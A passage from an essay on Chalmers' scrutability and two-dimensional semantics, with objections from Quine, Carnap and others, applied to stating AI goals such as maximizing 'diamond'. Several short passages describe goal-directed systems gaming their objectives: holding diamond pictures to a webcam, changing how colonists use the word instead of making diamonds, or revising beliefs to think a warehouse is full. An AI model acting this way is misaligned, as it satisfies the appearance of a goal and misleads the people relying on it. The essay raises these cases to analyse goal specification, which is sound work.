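C₀ stands for the matching labels, C₁ for the jeweller's assurance, E₀ for her reliability and E₁ for the accuracy of the scales. If E₀ and E₁ are both false, both conditionals are still true as material conditionals. So C₀ and C₁ establish neither E₀ nor E₁.

Heck's own view of the a priori is closer to that of its best-known critic, W. V. Quine, but Heck claims only that the frontloading argument fails, not that its conclusion is false. Heck suggests that Chalmers' supporters might do better to argue case by case. For "diamond", they would ask whether PQTI already contains all the background information the reasoner needs.

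PQTI clearly settles the jeweller's case. It includes the arrangement of atoms in every stone in every shop, and in the stones from which people learned the word. The ideal reasoner can compare the stone with the ones people learned from, so it does not matter what the shops sell.

The preference for natural kinds is a harder case because it is a habit of inference. But P includes information about which things share an underlying structure, so the reasoner can check whether they do. People have adjusted to such information before. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stones called jade were two different minerals, now known as jadeite and nephrite, and people went on calling both jade. If the reasoner's use of "diamond" adapts in a similar way to what the stones turn out to be made of, she does not need to presume that they all share one structure.

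The test works less well where the base leaves a possibility open. For example, T as deRosset understands it does not exclude a caloric fluid. Similarly, there might be an undetected substance in diamonds that explains their hardness better than their carbon does. So for "diamond", the a priori thesis is still defensible against Heck's objection if Chalmers can find a version of T that excludes such substances. The thesis may be harder to defend for other concepts. Heck suggests that some habits of inference may come from growing up in a culture that privileges some people's rights over others'. If such a habit affected how a reasoner applied "harm", it is not obvious that anything in PQTI would correct it.

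### The ideal reasoner and self-doubt

Chalmers' ideal reasoner can take in a description of the whole universe and reason about it without limit. Heck agrees with Stanley that, because this idealization is so extreme, it is doubtful how much the theory can explain about the thoughts of human beings, who have to work to see what follows from what they believe. Chalmers thinks the idealization is basically about what a person would be justified in believing. He finds it useful to imagine perfect reasoners, but thinks it is not obvious that there could be one, as opposed to a series of better and better ones.

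The reasoner's beliefs about itself cause a more technical problem, which Chalmers discusses in the book's fifth excursus, *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt* (2012). In one example, John has taken a drug that makes people incompetent at arithmetic, so that any arithmetical belief he has is at most 50 per cent likely to be true. He says that 57 + 65 = 122, and then finds out about the drug. It now seems irrational for his credence in the sum (his degree of belief, from 0 to 1) to be above 0.5. The same seems true if John has not taken the drug but is only supposing that he has.

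Let M be the sum and U the statement "my judgments about M have at most a 50 per cent chance of being correct". Let cr(M | U) be the credence that it is rational to have in M on the supposition that U is true. If John really has taken the drug, then:

- cr(U | PQTI) = 1, because U is true of John and so should be scrutable from PQTI.
- cr(M | U) ≤ 0.5, because of what U implies about his arithmetic.
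- cr(M | PQTI) ≤ 0.5, unless something else in PQTI restores his confidence in M.

M is true, but John cannot derive it from PQTI, which would refute the conditional thesis for that base. The problem extends beyond arithmetic, since a drug that disrupted all reasoning would cast doubt on every derivation. It also arises without drugs, because many people are unreliable reasoners.

Chalmers considers several replies. Adding M to the base would handle this sum, but the base would have to grow considerably to handle everything else. An ideally rational John might be certain of M even on the supposition that U is true, but he would then be certain of the sum while accepting that his judgment about it was unreliable. Chalmers compares this with saying "It is raining and I do not believe it is raining." John could also inspect his own reasoning and find it sound, but if he supposes that his reasoning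 is unreliable, he has to disregard any introspective evidence to the contrary.

David Christensen observed in 2007 that self-doubt affects even logic, because nobody can completely rule out having taken a drug that disrupts logical reasoning. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that she has taken such a drug. Her credence in some logical truth would be 0.5 if she had taken it and 1 if she had not. Her overall credence should then be 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.9995, although philosophers commonly hold that the rational credence in a logical truth is exactly 1.

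*Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt* solves the problem by separating ordinary principles of inference from what Chalmers calls level-crossing principles, which limit a thinker's confidence in other matters according to his beliefs about his own abilities. Chalmers illustrates what he calls insulated cognition with Achilles, an imagined thinker who can ignore level-crossing principles. When Achilles learns that he is unreliable at arithmetic, he believes it, but he does arithmetic as before and concludes that 57 + 65 = 122.

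Chalmers also stipulates that Achilles cannot introspect while he is in the insulated mode. Suppose Achilles came to think that he had taken a pill that makes all his mathematical beliefs false. If he then noticed that he believed Fermat's Last Theorem, he would infer by ordinary logic that the theorem was false. He cannot perceive anything either, since he might otherwise discover his beliefs by watching his own behaviour.

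Chalmers then defines conditional scrutability in terms of insulated credence, which he writes as cr*. A truth S is scrutable from B if cr*(S | B) is high or, in the strictest version, equals 1. In John's case, cr*(M | U) can be 1, because a proof of the sum supports M just as well whether or not John is able to use it. PQTI therefore no longer prevents him from deriving M.

The a priori thesis needs less repair. An arithmetical truth M is a priori, so every material conditional that ends in M is also a priori, even if its first part describes a world in which the reasoner has taken the drug. At worst, self-doubt keeps the reasoner from being certain, and Chalmers can use insulation to restore certainty. He leaves open whether the inferential thesis faces a problem at all. If people had to reason ideally to find out that they were unreliable, they would no longer be unreliable once they had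 done so, and "I am unreliable" would be a Fitchian truth.

Chalmers accepts that insulated cognition, which ignores evidence of one's own mistakes, is irrational in a limited sense. But he argues that if Achilles is otherwise fully rational and reasons only from what he already believes, Achilles will end up with at least as many true beliefs as a fully rational thinker, and with more when the evidence against his reliability is misleading. This does not hold if Achilles also makes ordinary errors of reasoning, since he will go on making them when a fully rational thinker would stop.

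The repair works better for defining what follows from a base than for designing a machine to derive it, because any real AI system will make ordinary errors. A system with evidence that it misapplies "diamond" should lower its confidence and check with someone, although the ideal reasoner who sets the standard for its answers would do neither.

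## How derivation gives a concept its primary intension

PQTI describes only our world, but a goal concept also has to apply in worlds its users never expected to be in. Chalmers therefore extends scrutability to every way the world might turn out to be. He then uses the extended thesis to define a kind of meaning, the primary intension, which determines what a word applies to under each hypothesis about the world.

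### From our world to every scenario

A sentence is epistemically possible if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. "Water is not H₂O" is false, but it is epistemically possible because chemists had to do experiments to find that out. "Seven is an even number" is not epistemically possible, since reasoning alone shows that it is false. Chalmers uses this notion to define generalized scrutability, the thesis that there is a compact class of sentences such that, for every epistemically possible sentence S, an ideal reasoner could derive S from some epistemically possible selection of sentences in that class.

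The reason for extending the thesis is that a derivation from a description does not depend on the description being true. If the reasoner knows a priori that water is H₂O if the world is as PQTI describes it, she should be able to do the same with a false description. Chalmers takes this step tentatively in his lecture slides, writing that scrutability in our world is "presumably" an instance of something more general. The base may also need more terms. For example, redness in some possible world could be a simple quality spread over the surface of an apple, as it perhaps seems to be when we look at one. If nothing in our world has such a quality, PQTI has no term for it, but a base for all possibilities would need one.

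Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, builds scenarios out of complete descriptions. A description is complete if it is epistemically possible and leaves no question open. In a language with only three sentences, "It is raining", "The lamp is on" and "I am upstairs", the description "It is raining and the lamp is on" is incomplete until one adds either "I am upstairs" or its negation. Each of the three sentences can be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. Several complete descriptions can express the same possibility, for instance by listing the same facts in a different order, so a scenario is the class of all complete descriptions that imply one another.

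Real scenarios need infinitely long descriptions in an idealized language. The descriptions use "I" and "now" to mark a person and a time at the centre of the scenario. All their other terms are neutral, which rules out words such as "water". If "water" were allowed, someone could put "water is H₂O" into the description of a world whose seas contain something else.

Chalmers constructs scenarios from sentences rather than using the possible worlds of metaphysics. Some philosophers believe that God exists necessarily, although nobody can prove it a priori. On their view, there is no possible world without God, but there is still a scenario without God, because a priori reasoning cannot rule it out. Using sentences lets Chalmers include that scenario without deciding whether God exists necessarily. He has to assume that every epistemically possible sentence is part of some complete description,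 and he admits that his argument for this is not a rigorous proof.

### Truth at a scenario

Let D be a complete description of a scenario *w*. A sentence S is:

- true at *w* if "if D, then S" is a priori;
- false at *w* if "if D, then not S" is a priori;
- indeterminate at *w* if the reasoner can derive from D that S has no definite truth-value.

The primary intension of S is the function that assigns one of these values to S at each scenario. In the three-sentence language, the primary intension of "It is raining and the lamp is on" has the value true at two scenarios and false at the other six.

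An a priori sentence is true at every scenario, so "7 + 3 = 10" has the same primary intension as every other truth of arithmetic. Jago, in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, objects that people seem to gain information from logical inference, which an account like this has trouble explaining. He proposes adding scenarios that are impossible, but not obviously so. The objection matters for describing what a limited reasoner has yet to work out, but it matters less for stating a goal, since the same result satisfies both "make ten diamonds" and "make seven plus three diamonds".

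For a general term such as "diamond", a scenario needs individuals to which the term can apply. Chalmers constructs them from phrases. Suppose D implies that the largest stone in the vault is the stone Ana sold in May. The two phrases then belong to the same group of equivalent phrases, and the group stands for one individual. If D also implies that the largest stone in the vault is a diamond, this individual is in the extension of "diamond" at *w*. The reasoner finds the whole extension at *w* by checking every individual this way. The primary intension of "diamond" maps each scenario to the term's extension there.

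The same construction works for concepts that nobody has put into words. *The Components of Content* treats a concept as a mental token meant to pick something out, and so as having an extension.

### Water on Earth and Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its seas and taps has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. If Twin Earth is a distant planet, most philosophers agree that it has no water, because our word "water" refers to the liquid around us. But if chemists announced tomorrow that every earlier analysis was mistaken and that our own seas contain XYZ, people would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the seas contain no water.

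The primary intension of "water" gives the word's extension under each hypothesis of this kind. It picks out H₂O in a scenario where the liquid around the speaker is H₂O, and XYZ where that liquid is XYZ.

The secondary intension applies to worlds that could have existed but do not. Saul Kripke argued that, since water is in fact H₂O, it is H₂O in every possible world. If XYZ had filled the seas, they would have contained something other than water. English marks the difference with the form of the verb. "If the seas contain XYZ" is about the actual world, whereas "if the seas had contained XYZ" is about a different world, with "water" still referring to what it actually refers to.

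In *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Chalmers combines the two in a matrix. Each row is a hypothesis about which world is actual, and each column is a world in which to apply the word.

| If the actual world is | "water" in the H₂O world | "water" in the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
| the H₂O world | H₂O | H₂O |
| the XYZ world | XYZ | XYZ |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the primary intension, because each cell on it has the same world as its row and column. The top row gives the secondary intension, because the actual world is the H₂O world. In the top right cell, "water" picks out any H₂O in the XYZ world, even if there is none in its seas.

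For the expression "H₂O", all four cells would contain H₂O. "Water" and "H₂O" therefore have the same secondary intension but different primary intensions. Chalmers uses this to explain how "water is H₂O" can be true in every possible world although nobody could have discovered it by reasoning alone.

Philosophers disagree about what such a matrix represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) describes the matrix as a formal tool whose rows each theorist has to interpret. David Kaplan used the rows to represent the situations in which someone utters a word such as "I". Robert Stalnaker used them to explain what people communicate when they do not fully know what their words mean. Lewis, Jackson and Chalmers make the more ambitious and controversial claim that words of all kinds have a component of meaning that speakers can know a priori. A goal concept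 needs this last version because it has to apply under hypotheses that nobody has tested.

### "Diamond" in four scenarios

The table extends Chalmers' treatment of "water" to "diamond". Its verdicts are inferred from his method and are not his own. In all four scenarios, the speakers at the centre learned the word from hard, clear stones that people mined, cut and sold.

| Scenario | Are the mined stones diamonds? | What about other candidates? |
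|---|---|---|
| Ordinary carbon: the stones are lattices of carbon atoms that have no parts, as the programmers of 1910 believed | Yes (clear) | Glass imitations are not (clear) |
| Composite carbon: the same lattices, but each atom consists of smaller parts | Yes (clear) | Crystals of carbon-14 (open) |
| Look-alike: all the mined stones are lattices of another element | Yes (fairly clear) | Carbon lattices that no speaker has come across are probably not (open) |
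| Simulation: a computer produces the stones and everything else the speakers have ever perceived | Probably (open) | Carbon lattices outside the simulation are probably not (open) |

The composite scenario is the one in which Yudkowsky's type-6 token failed. The verdict is clear because people who learned the word by handling such stones did not have to assume that the stones' atoms were indivisible.

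The look-alike scenario parallels the XYZ case, and the verdict is fairly clear because every mined stone has the same composition. If half the stones were carbon and half were another element, speakers might apply the word to both kinds, as they did with jade, or only to the kind they had encountered first. The word's extension could then be indeterminate.

By contrast, Yudkowsky's stipulated definition requires nuclei with six protons, so the look-alike stones don't count as diamonds, however many people have called them that. Designers therefore have to decide whether they mean what the ordinary word picks out or what their definition does, since the two differ in this scenario, though they agree in the composite one.

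Chalmers' space also includes scenarios in which the speakers are brains in vats, so "diamond" needs a value in the simulation too. One reason to call the simulated stones diamonds is that the speakers learned the word from them and have never used it for anything else. But the speakers may take for granted that a diamond is a solid piece of matter, and might say that there had never been any diamonds if they learned that they were in a simulation. Chalmers and Jackson allow in a footnote that some concepts lose determinate application in scenarios that depart greatly from what we presuppose about the world. A simulation may be such a scenario.

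The primary intension still gives some guidance here. AIXI-atomic tried to make diamonds in an outer universe that it took to be simulating everything its programmers had ever seen. But the programmers had never handled anything in that universe, so its carbon lattices are probably not diamonds, just as XYZ on Twin Earth is not water.

The verdicts also depend on who is using the word. Chalmers and Jackson give the example of the astronomer Leverrier, who used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Suppose his wife knew only that Neptune was something her husband was looking for. Leverrier could know a priori that Neptune, if it existed, disturbed the orbit of Uranus, but his wife could not. To work out what her word referred to, she would need information about his intentions. Similarly, a programmer who knows little about gems may use "diamond" for whatever gemmologists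 call "diamond". An AI system that adopted the programmer's concept would have to consult gemmologists, whereas one that adopted a gemmologist's concept would look at the stones.

### Judging cases without a definition

All these verdicts came from judging described cases, without defining "diamond" or "water". The best-known evidence that people can judge this way concerns knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists agree that he refuted the definition.

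In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's inferred belief is true and justified, yet it does not seem to be knowledge.

Because readers need only the description to reach this verdict, as with the stopped clock, Chalmers and Jackson consider the conditional "If the description is true, Smith does not know" plausibly a priori. Philosophers would test any new definition of knowledge against their verdicts on cases like Smith's, so those verdicts do not depend on the definition.

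The verdicts do not seem to follow from a finite list of sufficient conditions either. "A belief based only on inference from a false belief is not knowledge" covers Smith's case, but later writers found cases that needed further conditions. Chalmers and Jackson argue that a finite list would give us the definition that philosophers have failed to find. Jackson is somewhat more hopeful than Chalmers about finite definitions, especially if philosophers may tidy up a confused concept.

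A person who cannot define a concept might still reach verdicts about cases by working through rules in order. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers (2021) sketches such rules for knowledge, some giving final verdicts and others provisional ones. If a claim is false, or the person does not believe it, the final verdict is that she does not know it. If she has a justified true belief, the provisional verdict is that she knows. (A stray negation sign in the paper reverses this rule.) If the belief rests on a falsehood, the final verdict is that she does not know. If it is true by luck, the provisional verdict is that she does not know. The reasoner stops at the first final verdict. If there is none, the last provisional verdict stands, and if there are no verdicts at all, the case is indeterminate.

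Under the third rule, Smith provisionally has knowledge, but the fourth rule reverses that result. A short list of rules like this would get some hard cases wrong, and Chalmers calls the result an approximate primary intension. In his view, the full primary intension depends on a concept's inferential role, the pattern of inferences that lead to and from it. The same idea underlies Rudolf Carnap's proposal to find out what a word means by asking its users about described cases.

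The method works for names too. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and that his friend Gödel stole the proof and published it. Someone who learned that this had really happened would conclude that Gödel was a thief, not that "Gödel" had referred to Schmidt all along. So "Gödel" does not mean "whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Kripke used the case to argue against the view that names are disguised descriptions. Chalmers agrees, but points out that our judgment about the case gives part of the primary intension of "Gödel".

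### Which intension a goal should follow

Chalmers holds that each intension plays some of the roles philosophers expect meaning to play, and that neither is *the* meaning of a word. His theory therefore leaves designers to decide which one a goal should follow. The rest of the argument is an inference from his definitions.

A concept's primary and secondary intensions pick out the same things in the actual world. But a planner's choice of action can depend on which intension it uses, because it has to evaluate possible futures, and some of its actions may change what people use a word for.

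Suppose a system has the goal of supplying a new colony on another planet with as much diamond as possible. The stones mined as diamond on Earth are carbon. With the energy it has, the system could make either 100 tonnes of carbon lattice or 300 tonnes of a look-alike. The colonists' children will learn the word "diamond" from whatever stones the system makes, since they will never see any others.

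If the system follows the secondary intension, it keeps the word's current reference. The carbon then counts as 100 tonnes of diamond and the look-alike as none, so the system makes carbon. If it follows the primary intension, it treats each future as a hypothesis about the actual world, with one of the colony's children at the centre. Whichever stones it makes will then count as diamonds, so it makes the look-alike, which yields 300 tonnes instead of 100.

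The argument for the secondary intension is that people who want diamonds want more of the stuff they already call by that name. They would not be satisfied if someone taught their grandchildren to use the word for something cheaper. A goal that follows the primary intension of future speakers gives the system an incentive to change what those speakers call diamonds when that is easier than making diamonds. The danger is similar to that of an agent holding pictures of diamonds up to its own webcam.

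The argument for the primary intension is that the secondary one depends on facts the designers may not have. Suppose they assume the mined stones are carbon and write "carbon lattice" into the goal, but the stones turn out to be the look-alike. The system will then fill the colony with a material that nobody has ever called diamond. Describing the substance builds the designers' chemical assumptions into the goal, just as the type-6 token did. The primary intension determines what "diamond" refers to under each hypothesis, so the system can correct those assumptions.

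Some goals are about what something does for people. Designers who wanted the colonists to have enough to drink, for example, might be glad to see XYZ in the taps if it quenched their thirst and kept them healthy. But the designers could state this goal as "a liquid that people can safely drink", which would apply to XYZ on either intension.

The system can satisfy the considerations on both sides, because they concern different steps of the decision. It can use the primary intension to determine what "diamond" refers to under each hypothesis about its present world, with its designers at the centre. It can then hold that reference fixed while comparing the futures its actions would bring about. Each hypothesis corresponds to a row of the matrix, and the system evaluates every future along that row. Chalmers' two-dimensional intension is the function that gives the extension for each such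 pair of a scenario and a world.

This changes the utilities in the formula for expected utility. Suppose the system is 90 per cent sure that the mined stones are carbon and 10 per cent sure that they are the look-alike. The expected amount of diamond is then:

- for making carbon, 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 tonnes;
- for making the look-alike, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 300 = 30 tonnes.

The system should make carbon. If it tests the mined stones and finds that they are the look-alike, the amounts become 0 tonnes for carbon and 300 for the look-alike, so it should make the look-alike. It has a reason to run the test if doing so takes few resources, since with the test it can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 = 120 tonnes. It gains nothing by changing how the colonists talk, because what the word refers to depends on the stones the system's designers learned it from.

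For some concepts, the choice between the two intensions makes no difference. Chalmers thinks that "friend", "philosopher" and "consciousness" are neutral terms, which apply in the same way whether we treat a world as actual or as merely possible. Friends don't share a hidden substance in the way that all water shares a chemical composition, so a discovery about actual friends could not change what would count as a friend in another possible world. If "pain" refers only to how pain feels, it is neutral too, and a system told to prevent pain would have the same goal on either intension.

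## Objections from Carnap's failure, holism and revisable meaning

The verdicts on "water", "knowledge" and "diamond" rest on two assumptions. The first is that an ideal reasoner can reach them from a description of the case, without a definition. The second is that they are part of the word's meaning, so someone who came to judge the same cases differently would be using a different concept. Many philosophers reject one or both assumptions, for reasons that go back to the failure of Carnap's attempt to derive all truths from a small base.

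### Carnap's *Aufbau*

Rudolf Carnap, whose method of described cases Chalmers later adopted, published *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World") in 1928. As Donaldson describes it, Carnap began with a language whose only non-logical term was for remembered similarity, which relates two of a person's experiences if she remembers the earlier one as partly similar to the later one. By an experience Carnap meant everything the person is aware of at one moment, and he did not assume that it had parts such as colours or sounds. He wanted to define such parts first, then physical objects, then other people's minds, and finally social things such as states and customs. For example, he proposed to define sight, without mentioning eyes or light, as the sense whose qualities vary in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position in the visual field.

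If all of Carnap's definitions had worked, a programmer could have replaced "diamond" with a very long statement about remembered similarities, and no change in physical theory would have affected that statement.

Carnap's project ran into trouble at its first stage. His language had no word for red, so he had to define red as a class of experiences that all resemble one another. Suppose a person has three experiences, one of red and green patches, one of green and blue, and one of blue and red. Any two of them share a colour, so Carnap's procedure groups all three as if they had one colour in common, but no colour occurs in all three. Nelson Goodman pressed this objection in 1951. Carnap had known that unlucky combinations could upset the procedure but assumed they would not occur.

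The step from experiences to the physical world caused a worse problem. Carnap wanted to assign colours to points in space and time, with sentences of the form "quality q is at point x". Roughly, his rules were that colours should go where they best fit what people see, that they should change as little as possible, and that later experiences can lead to a new assignment. If Ana sees a round red patch, the rules might assign red to the surface of a ball. If she walks up to it and finds a poster, they assign red to the paper instead.

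W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, objected that Carnap's rules for assigning colours to points do not translate "is at" into the language of experience. They tell people how to use the phrase but not how to do without it, so it remains an extra, undefined term. A translation would have to list the experiences that make "red is at point x" true. No such list exists, because the best place for the colour depends on everything else that people experience.

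As Donaldson explains, Chalmers accepts the usual verdict that Carnap's thesis is false but defends a similar thesis that links the base to other truths differently. He requires only that an ideal reasoner could work out the other truths from the base. Rules for using "is at" would allow this as well as a definition would, provided that the reasoner can know the rules a priori. Gettier's counterexamples refute only definitions, so they don't count against his thesis.

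The other problems of the *Aufbau* come from its limited base, so giving up definitions does not solve them. Chalmers deals with Goodman's puzzle by including terms for colour experiences in Q, and with Chisholm's argument about doorknobs by including physical truths in P. The mathematician Max Newman's objection, that a purely structural description gives almost no information about the world, also concerns the base.

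Polger doubts that Chalmers can separate his thesis from Carnap's so easily. Chalmers' main evidence that people can derive truths a priori without definitions is the Gettier case. Polger sees no reason to think that readers judge that case without empirical information, although he admits he cannot explain what they do instead. If he is right, the failure of definitions may be a sign that the derivations are not a priori. Whether they are depends on whether anything is a priori, and Quine's article has persuaded many philosophers that nothing is.

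### Quine's argument from revision

Quine compared a person's beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. An unexpected observation conflicts with the person's beliefs as a whole, and the person can choose which one to give up. Suppose a chemist believes that diamonds scratch glass, and then finds that a stone she takes for a diamond does not scratch a plate she takes for glass. She can give up the general belief, or decide that the stone is not a diamond, that the plate is not glass, or that she is hallucinating.

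Quine concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may", if people make drastic enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs. He also concluded that no statement is immune to revision, not even the law of excluded middle, which says that for any statement, either it or its negation is true. Some theorists had proposed giving up this law to simplify quantum mechanics, and Quine asked how that differed in principle from Einstein's physics replacing Newton's.

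The argument threatens scrutability because the conditional "if D, then S", where D describes a whole scenario, has to be a priori. If reasonable people could reject any such conditional, no description of a world would settle which things in it are diamonds. There is also a practical danger that an AI system could keep believing it had filled a warehouse with diamond, whatever the warehouse actually contained, by changing its other beliefs to fit.

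A common reply is that people can know something a priori and still have reason to give it up, for instance when a leading mathematician tells them their proof is wrong. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, agrees, but thinks relying on this reply alone would concede too much. He does not think Quine has refuted a traditional view on which ideal reflection makes some a priori truths certain.

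He prefers a reply that Paul Grice and Peter Strawson gave in 1956. People can give up a sentence because they think it is false, or because they have begun to use its words differently. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, people would stop accepting "all bachelors are unmarried" without discovering any married bachelors in the old sense. A sentence can therefore be a priori even though people could come to reject it, as long as they could reject it only by changing a concept or by reasoning badly.

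Quine can answer that nobody has a principled way to tell the two kinds of rejection apart. Chalmers offers one, using Carnap's method of cases. In his example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. When Fred meets a tidy, unmarried 25-year-old, he says the man is no bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. When he meets a 35-year-old with a spotless flat, he points to the mess in the man's sock drawer. He can hold on to his sentence forever in this way.

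Chalmers asks what Fred would have said about the 25-year-old if someone had described the man to him beforehand. If Fred would have refused to call him a bachelor, then Fred had an unusual concept all along, and Chalmers calls his later judgment prefigured. If Fred would have called him a bachelor, the judgment is postfigured, and Fred has changed his concept so that he can keep accepting his sentence.

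In this form the test counts every mistake as part of the concept. If a woman is disposed to judge in every case that 36 + 27 = 73, the test implies that she means something by those symbols that makes the sentence true. Chalmers therefore asks what a person would say if she reasoned ideally. But if ideal reasoning means ideal *a priori* reasoning, he is relying on the notion of apriority, which Quine disputes.

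### The credence test

To avoid this, Chalmers restates the test in terms of credences. Let cr₁ be a person's credences before she receives some evidence E, and cr₂ her credences afterwards. Then

cr₂(S) = cr₁(S | E)

must hold if she is fully rational, if E is all the relevant evidence she has gained, and if the content of the sentence S has not changed. This is a version of conditionalization, the standard rule for updating beliefs in Bayesian theories of rationality. It requires her to end up as confident in S as she previously was on the supposition of E. If she is rational and E is her total evidence, but the two sides differ, then S no longer has the same content.

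Hilary Putnam supplied a good test case with the sentence "all cats are animals", which looks like a truth of meaning. He argued that if we discovered that the furry creatures in our houses were robots controlled from Mars, while all the other creatures we see were organic, we would say that cats had turned out not to be animals.

Suppose three people each give E a probability of 0.001 and are certain that cats are animals if E is false. Ruth agrees with Putnam, and her credence in S given E is only 0.05. Her overall credence in S is then 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.99905. Omar and Lena think that if the creatures are robots, they were never cats, so their credence in S given E is 0.98. Their overall credence is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.99998. All three then learn that E is true.

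| | Credence in S before the news | Credence in S given E, before the news | Credence in S after the news | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.99905 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No sign of a changed concept |
| Omar | 0.99998 | 0.98 | 0.98 | No sign of a changed concept |
| Lena | 0.99998 | 0.98 | 0.05 | Changed concept or irrationality |

Before the news, all three were almost certain that cats are animals, so their confidence would hardly have distinguished them. Ruth gives up the sentence without changing her concept, so it was never a priori for her in the sense that allows certainty on ideal reflection. Lena reaches the same opinion as Ruth, but if she was rational throughout, she now means something different by one of the words. The test cannot show whether she changed her concept or reasoned badly. It also can't show that Ruth's concept stayed the same, since a person's credences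 might match even if her concept had changed.

The test makes Quine's claims harder to defend. To show that rational people can hold on to any sentence without changing a concept, he would need cr₁(S | E) never to be low, whatever the sentence S and the evidence E. That is obviously false, since most people have a low credence in "all bachelors are untidy" on the supposition that there is a tidy, unmarried man of 25.

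The claim that no sentence is immune to revision is more plausible. It requires that for every sentence there is some possible evidence on which the person's credence in it would be low. Testimony might provide such evidence for most sentences, since almost anyone would doubt a sum if enough mathematicians rejected it, but Chalmers points out that this is no evidence that the sum is not a priori. In *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, his handout on the subject, he adds that the strategy does not work for the material conditionals that define primary intensions. These have the form "if D, then S", where D specifies a full scenario together with all the evidence in it. The reasoner has already taken into account any new evidence that agrees with D, and evidence that conflicts with D is a reason to think that D is false, not that the conditional is.

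### Whether the reply assumes what Quine denies

Quine argues in the first four sections of his article that philosophers can explain analyticity, synonymy and meaning only in terms of one another. A follower of Quine can say that the clause "if the content of S has not changed" in Chalmers' principle assumes the disputed notion of meaning, and that "fully rational" may do the same if people can explain rationality only in terms of what is a priori.

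Chalmers lists both complaints in his handout and claims to defend the a priori on "partly independent grounds". The test requires understanding conditional probability and rational inference, which someone could do without first accepting that there are a priori truths. But he concedes that he has not explained the a priori in wholly independent terms. For example, he may need it to say which descriptions count as scenarios.

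Brett Topey argues in *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms* that even the modest answer fails. On Chalmers' account, rational people sometimes break the rule of conditionalization for sentences, and only a change of meaning can explain how they remain rational when they do. Topey replies that choices about how to use words can be rational or irrational. If the norms of rationality also cover these choices, there are no exceptions for changes of meaning to explain.

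The word "planet" illustrates the disagreement. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune about as large as Pluto. The following year the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded both. Suppose that in 1990 an astronomer had a credence of 0.9 in "Pluto is a planet", conditional on bodies like Eris existing, because she thought that they would be planets too. In 2006 her credence was 0.02. By Chalmers' test, if she was rational, the content of "planet" had changed for her. A follower of Quine can say that she had good reasons for the new classification, of the same sort that lead scientists to change their theories, and that calling one part of the revision a change of meaning adds nothing.

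Topey also thinks Chalmers has made Quine's premises look more radical than they are. Quine could not have meant that every hypothesis is as reasonable as any other, since he called belief in Homer's gods a scientific error. Topey reads him as relying on the physicist Pierre Duhem's thesis that an experiment never contradicts a single hypothesis by itself, because a hypothesis predicts something only in combination with others. On this reading, *Two Dogmas* needs little more than Duhem's thesis and doubts about meaning. *Quinean Updates* (2018) also defends Quine, arguing that his two claims are largely consistent with Bayesian updating.

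The test also requires the words in E to keep their meaning. Donaldson gives the example of a woman who believes, on misleading evidence, that woodchucks and groundhogs are different species, although both words name the same animal. If someone tells her that three groundhogs are in a field, she will say that it contains no woodchucks, but she would say that it does contain woodchucks if the description used that word instead. Chalmers responds by requiring descriptions in the basic vocabulary, but admits that the dispositional method cannot detect changes in the meaning of that vocabulary.

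So the charge of circularity is fair if the aim is to convert a follower of Quine. It matters less to designers who want to know whether a system's goal has shifted, because they can use the test without a theory of meaning. Suppose that in 1990 a system had the goal of photographing every planet. If it followed the astronomers, it dropped Pluto from its list in 2006, although Pluto had not changed and nobody had discovered anything surprising about its surface. Its designers could see that its category of planets had changed by comparing its new verdict with the one it had previously given for such a case, but they would still have to decide whether they wanted that change.

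### Identity and simplicity

In *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999), Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker raised a different problem for a priori derivation. They discussed whether consciousness is hard to explain physically because nobody can analyse the concept in physical terms. They argued that nobody can derive truths about water from microphysics by conceptual analysis either, and that scientists can explain water anyway.

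Block and Stalnaker's main reason concerns how people come to accept identities such as "water is H₂O". Chemists find that wherever there is water there is H₂O, and that the two boil, freeze and dissolve salt under the same conditions. These findings fit both the view that water is H₂O and the view that they are two things that always occur together. Chemists choose the identity because it is simpler and leaves no coincidence to explain. Block and Stalnaker compare this to two historians, one studying Mark Twain and the other Samuel Clemens, who discover that their subjects did the same things on the same days. It would be foolish to look for a law connecting the two lives, because there was only one man, but the historians cannot deduce that from their lists of events. If accepting an identity depends on judgments of simplicity, and such judgments are empirical, then someone who relied only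 on concepts and a microphysical description could not conclude that water is H₂O.

Chalmers and Jackson reply that scientists need simplicity mainly to arrive at the base. A chemist who has made only some observations must choose among many theories, but the ideal reasoner is spared this choice because she knows from PQTI what the liquid in the seas consists of, how it looks and behaves, and that there is nothing else. She is like a historian who has watched Samuel Clemens sign his books "Mark Twain" and knows that nobody else ever used the name. If she still had to choose between hypotheses, she could prefer the simpler one. This preference need not rest on experience, and if it does not, the conditional remains a priori.

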